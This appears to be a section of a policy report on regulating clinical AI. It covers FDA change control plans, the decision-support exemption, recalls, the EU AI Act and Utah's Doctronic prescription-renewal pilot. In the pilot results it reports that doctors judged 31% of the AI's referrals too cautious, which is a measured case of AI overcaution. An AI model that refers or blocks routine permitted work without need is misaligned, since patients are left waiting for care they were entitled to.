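The FDA's answer is the *predetermined change control plan*, in which a company asks for approval of future changes when it applies to sell the device. The agency published guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it as FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts:

1. The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes that the company intends to make.
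2. The *modification protocol* sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, including the scores that the new version must achieve.
3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will reduce the risks.

The company can then make the listed changes without another application, as long as it follows the protocol. The plan must keep the device within its intended use.

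The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the example of software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The company plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while detecting nearly as many real emergencies. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but suppose the original version detects 80% of emergencies and the plan allows a new version's detection rate to be at most two percentage points lower.

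The company tests a retrained version that detects 79.5% of 4,000 recorded emergencies. The margin of error is about 1.25 points either way, so the true rate is probably at least 78.25%, above the minimum of 78%. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the plan covers the change, and the company can release the new version after updating the label and telling users. With only 1,000 emergencies, the margin would be 2.5 points and the true rate could be as low as 77%, so the new version would fail. The protocol should therefore fix the size of the test in advance, because otherwise a company could keep adding cases until its model passed.

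If the company finds that the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this, it needs a new submission even if it makes no further change to the software, because prediction was not in the plan. Doctors would use a prediction differently from an alarm about current instability, and nobody has tested the software for that use. A listed change can also fall outside the plan if the company departs from the protocol, for example by using a different standard to decide which diagnoses were correct. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal.

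The intensive-care example compares each new version with the original, not with the previous update, which prevents small losses from adding up. If each update were allowed to be two percentage points worse than the one before, ten updates could lower detection from 80% to 60% without any single one failing. The same comparison would help with frequently retrained weapons under Directive 3000.09.

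### Decision support that needs no review

In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) and the training organisation CITI Program explain the four conditions, which are roughly that the software:

- does not analyse medical images or signals;
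- works with medical information, such as patient records and trusted clinical references;
- supports a professional's decision without driving it;
- lets the professional review the basis for its advice independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The last condition relies on the professional to check the software's recommendations. This works well for a program that warns a doctor about two drugs that interact and links to the evidence. It is much less convincing for a risk score that combines many measurements, especially when a nurse has 20 other alerts to check. In 2021, Epic said its customers had "complete transparency" into the sepsis model, but the Michigan researchers were concerned about its opacity. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* also lists time-critical use among the features that can bring software under FDA oversight. A company that sells sepsis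 alerts therefore can't safely assume that the exemption applies.

The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026. It will now ease enforcement for certain software that gives a professional a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Critics of the 2022 version had argued that it imposed conditions that were not in the law and held back useful products. Sometimes only one treatment makes sense, and forcing software to list alternatives would not make anyone safer. But a single answer gives a busy doctor less reason to consider other possibilities. The FDA did not ask for public comment before making the revision. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size.

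Software that qualifies for the exemption needs no change control plan, because the FDA does not review it as a device. Hospitals must find out for themselves whether it works on their patients, but Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without testing them.

### A general chatbot used for diagnosis

Suppose a company sells a chatbot for writing, programming and answering questions, and a man with chest pain asks it whether he is having a heart attack. He is using it for diagnosis, but the company may not have intended that. If the company advertised the chatbot as a way to check symptoms, it would probably be selling a medical device. The exemption for decision support would not apply, because it covers advice to professionals, not patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to patient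 software that meets the definition of a device.

It makes sense to focus on the company's purpose, because people also look up symptoms in books and search engines, and regulating every source of information as a device would be unworkable. But the man's risk from a wrong answer is the same whatever the advertisement promised. A disclaimer may not protect the company, since JD Supra notes that what software does can count as well as what its maker claims. A chatbot promoted to doctors for reading scans would fail the exemption's first condition, because it analyses images.

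If the FDA treated a general chatbot as a device, a change control plan would fit it badly. The agency recommends that a plan list a small number of specific changes that the company can test. A new version of a chatbot may answer almost every medical question slightly differently, so the company could not list the changes in advance.

### A model that its vendor updates remotely

The version of a model that a hospital uses may change overnight. Whether the vendor needs permission for the update depends on the model's legal status. An exempt program needs no FDA review of the update. The vendor can update an authorised device without a new submission if the change follows an approved plan or is too minor to require one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance covers labelling and quality systems as well as changes to the device.

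The FDA is willing to consider plans under which software updates itself, and suggests that companies limit how much these updates can change. A plan should state how often updates will happen and whether every hospital will get the same one. It should also explain how the company will monitor performance in different groups of patients, and whether it can return devices to an earlier version. These are recommendations, so a company can propose another approach.

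An update that improves a model overall can still cause problems at one hospital. Suppose a new sepsis model ranks patients better but gives everyone lower scores. A hospital that kept its old threshold would receive fewer alerts and could miss more cases, even though the vendor's tests showed an improvement. The hospital can protect itself by running the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks without showing its alerts to staff, but only if the vendor tells it about the update and lets it delay the switch.

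### Recalls and missing evidence

The FDA had authorised about 950 AI devices by November 2024. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of these devices, or about 6%, had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total, MedTech Dive reported. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

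A later study of 903 devices, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, similarly linked missing information about clinical studies to a higher chance of recall. The estimated recall rate for devices with reports of incorrect use was about three times that of devices without them, but the plausible range ran from no increase to more than tenfold. Neither study shows that missing evidence causes recalls, since companies that skip clinical studies may also be careless in other ways.

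The 6% recall rate counts only the faults that somebody found, so the share of faulty devices may be higher. The first version of Epic's model ran in hundreds of hospitals for about three years before the Michigan results appeared, and other devices may have clean records because few people have tested them. The 903-device study cites an earlier evaluation that found public reports of clinical performance studies for only half of the FDA's AI devices. Many of those reports did not give enough detail to judge whether the device would work on other populations.

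### The EU rules

The European Union's AI Act adds to existing medical device law by imposing extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including many AI medical devices. In July 2026, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties. They will apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, and to most stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

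The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. It would be unfair to require companies to comply before they know what the tests are, but the postponement leaves patients without the extra protection for longer.

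Manufacturers may not have to satisfy both sets of rules in full. The amendment exempts machinery from direct application of the AI Act, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* notes that it does not exempt medical devices. For devices, Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the European Commission can limit particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equal protection.

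Unlike US device law, the AI Act regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities, so a chatbot's developer can have duties even if it never intended the model to be used for diagnosis. But those duties concern the model as a whole and do not require the developer to show that the model can recognise a heart attack.

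## Prescription renewal by AI in Utah

In Utah, an AI system made by the company Doctronic may eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one first, whereas a sepsis alert has no effect until a nurse or doctor responds to it. The state and the company signed an agreement in October 2025 and announced the pilot on 6 January 2026. Seven months into the pilot, doctors were still approving every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The pilot had therefore tested the AI's recommendations but not its independent decisions.

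State and federal laws do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah's waiver lasts 12 months from signing, so the pilot needed an extension to continue past late October 2026. The agreement allows an extension of up to 12 months, but it is unclear whether the state granted it.

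### What the AI may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite the word "Draft" in its title, limits the AI mainly through a list of 192 drugs it may renew, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and inhalers. The AI may renew an existing prescription for a Utah resident for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

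Suppose a woman has run out of refills for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug on the list. Her request goes through these steps:

1. She creates an account, and an outside company verifies her identity.
2. She photographs her pill bottle. The software matches the name on the label to hers and reads the drug and dose.
3. Doctronic checks her pharmacy records through Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. If a newer prescription has a different dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.
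4. The AI asks why she takes the drug, how well it works, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or allergies. It also asks about her other medicines and any blood tests she was due to have.
5. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, the AI recommends renewal. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it sends the case to a doctor.
6. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

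She can also ask for a human review at any point. Under the agreement, doctors check the AI's decisions less closely as the pilot progresses.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

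Fierce Healthcare instead describes phase two as a review of a 10% sample, which would be a much weaker check.

Reviewing a renewal afterwards can still protect the patient. Someone who has taken lisinopril for years is unlikely to suffer serious harm from one more tablet, so a doctor who spots a mistake the next day can usually correct it in time. Phase three protects individual patients much less, because doctors review only a sample of renewals. Suppose a software fault causes 20 wrong renewals in a month. A 10% sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them, and a 5% sample about 64%. Doctors would probably discover the fault within a month or two, but they would not individually review most of the affected patients' renewals.

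### An interaction the patient has not mentioned

Suppose a man asks to renew apixaban, a blood thinner he takes to prevent a stroke. He has recently started taking ibuprofen every day for back pain. The combination raises his risk of serious bleeding, so a doctor should speak to him before he gets more apixaban. But he bought the ibuprofen at a supermarket and doesn't think of it as a medicine.

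| Safeguard | Would it catch the problem? |
|---|---|
| List of permitted drugs | No, because apixaban is on it |
| Identity check and photograph | No, because he is the right patient with the right bottle |
| Pharmacy records | No, because he bought the ibuprofen without a prescription |
| General question about other medicines | Only if he thinks to mention it |
| Question about ibuprofen by name | Probably, if he answers accurately |
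| Doctor's review | Only if the AI's interview contains a clue |
| Pharmacist | Possibly, if the pharmacist asks about painkillers |

If another doctor had prescribed the painkiller and a pharmacy had dispensed it, the pharmacy records should have revealed it. As it is, the AI and the reviewing doctor could both approve the renewal because they rely on the same incomplete interview. This is a common-cause failure, and a more careful doctor would not necessarily prevent it.

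The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) proposed tighter rules for apixaban and two similar drugs. Before each refill, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding, planned procedures and newly started painkillers such as aspirin. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor after about 90 days. For the man taking ibuprofen, the question about painkillers is the most useful change, because he could have a serious bleed well before his appointment.

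The office also considered requiring access to each patient's full medical record. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient collected, while a medical record may show new kidney disease, or that a hospital doctor stopped a drug whose prescription is still active. The office decided against this, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Instead, Doctronic would have to recommend that patients share their record or have a free video appointment, and note the reason if a patient declined.

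The office also argued that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a full record would matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the memorandum's proposals to require current laboratory results for apixaban and a blood test for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, since both drugs were on the list. For drugs like these, the case for requiring a full record is stronger than the office allowed, although even a full record would not include ibuprofen unless someone had written it down.

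### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information for the rest. They considered 31% of the AI's referrals too cautious.

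A second doctor reviewed the disputed renewals. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. At these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests, and for about 22 of them neither doctor would think the AI had enough information to justify renewing.

State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agree with one another. That is encouraging, but the doctors worked for Doctronic and were judging a recommendation the AI had already made, which makes automation bias more likely. A better test would have doctors decide before seeing the AI's answer, and interview some patients again to find what the AI had missed. The state has started an independent evaluation.

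Utah set a clearer standard for its second pilot, in which Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion's AI to agree with doctors on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's contract lists agreement with doctors as a benchmark but sets no minimum. If the state counted agreement in the same way for both companies, Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of Legion's standard.

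About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse. The state replied that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that firm blocks prevent the AI from supplying controlled substances.

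The pilot is still too small to reveal rare harms. If 250 patients had no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. If the next 1,000 patients had none either, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%, or about one patient in 400. A system that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year could still seriously harm about 240 people without contradicting the pilot's results.

### Missed doses and the doctors' objections

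The main argument for the pilot is that going without medicine is also dangerous. The policy memorandum cites estimates that patients who don't take their medicines as prescribed account for about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal to the state, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment.

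Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths, because forgetfulness, side effects and cost also keep people from taking their medicines. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions, but that figure includes cost. After three months, the state acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits, since it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

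On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment and that, without one, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for years.

The state refused the next day, arguing in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a doctor reviewed every decision. This is a good answer for phase one, but not for the later phases. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, focused on those phases and urged the board to oppose independent renewals until independently validated evidence showed that they were safe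 and effective. It pointed out that agreement with doctors is not enough to establish safety or effectiveness.

Ordinary care involves less review by doctors than the board's letter suggests. The policy memorandum notes that a covering doctor often works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can also give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation. But the memorandum concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that a long-term record is most useful for the chronic conditions that Doctronic handles.

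Those emergency refills would also make it safer to stop the pilot. The state can end the agreement at any time. If it did, a patient who relied on Doctronic could get up to 30 days' supply, or the amount last dispensed, while looking for a doctor. The board and the state have since set up a joint working group.

### Who is liable

Utah's waiver protects Doctronic from action by the state licensing division, as long as the company follows the agreement. It also protects a doctor from professional discipline merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal. It does not stop an injured patient from suing.

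It is uncertain how a court would treat such a lawsuit. The doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not decided whether an AI company has the same responsibility. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

In its terms of service, Doctronic asserted that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. According to the presentation to the medical board, changes made since the launch include clearer liability terms and the removal of one drug from the list. The drug was probably flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeat that the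 memorandum had proposed removing.

### When the clinician keeps the decision

Korom and colleagues (2025) tested a less independent use of AI in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, a study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Their tool, AI Consult, checked clinicians' notes during visits and warned them about possible mistakes, but the clinicians made the final decisions. The study compared clinicians who had the tool with those who did not, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics.

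Independent doctors who reviewed records of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. These are relative reductions, so if 100 visits in every 1,000 had involved a treatment error, the tool would have cut that to 87. The study did not find a statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can help clinicians avoid mistakes, but weaker evidence that it improves patients' health.

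It provides little evidence about an AI working alone, because a clinician can reject bad advice. If an AI gives harmful advice in ten of every 1,000 cases and clinicians reject it in eight of them, two patients receive the harmful treatment instead of ten. The AI in Utah also has to gather the facts itself, whereas a clinician in Nairobi could examine the patient and notice bruises the patient had not mentioned.

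### First prescriptions and hospital agents

In October 2026, Utah went beyond renewals, adding pilots for first acne prescriptions, refills and pelvic floor care plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). These pilots could eventually provide treatment without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). Nolla Health's acne system has three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). A first prescription is harder to check than a renewal because the patient has no history of taking the drug safely.

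The only consequential thing Doctronic's AI can do is send a pharmacy a renewal for a listed drug. An agent in a hospital's record system could have much wider permissions. The most limited kind can only read records, while others might draft notes and orders for a clinician to sign, or place orders themselves. Writing to the record carries a separate risk, because a false entry can mislead every clinician and agent who reads it later. If an agent wrongly deletes a patient's penicillin allergy, a doctor might prescribe penicillin to that patient months later.

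Public evidence on such agents comes mostly from simulations. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black et al., 2025) tested AI models on 300 tasks in a simulated record system, and the best model completed about 70%. Models have improved so much since then that this score is out of date. But many of the models tested were better at finding information than at taking actions such as placing orders, which is a good reason to test each permission separately. Utah's pilots are among the few sources of evidence from real patients in 2026, and they cover narrow tasks outside hospitals.

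A hospital can restrict an agent the way Utah restricted Doctronic, with measures such as a list of permitted drugs and a log of every decision. It should also give each agent its own account. The shared login on OpenAI's package server gave many agents the same access, and an agent using a doctor's login could do anything the doctor could.
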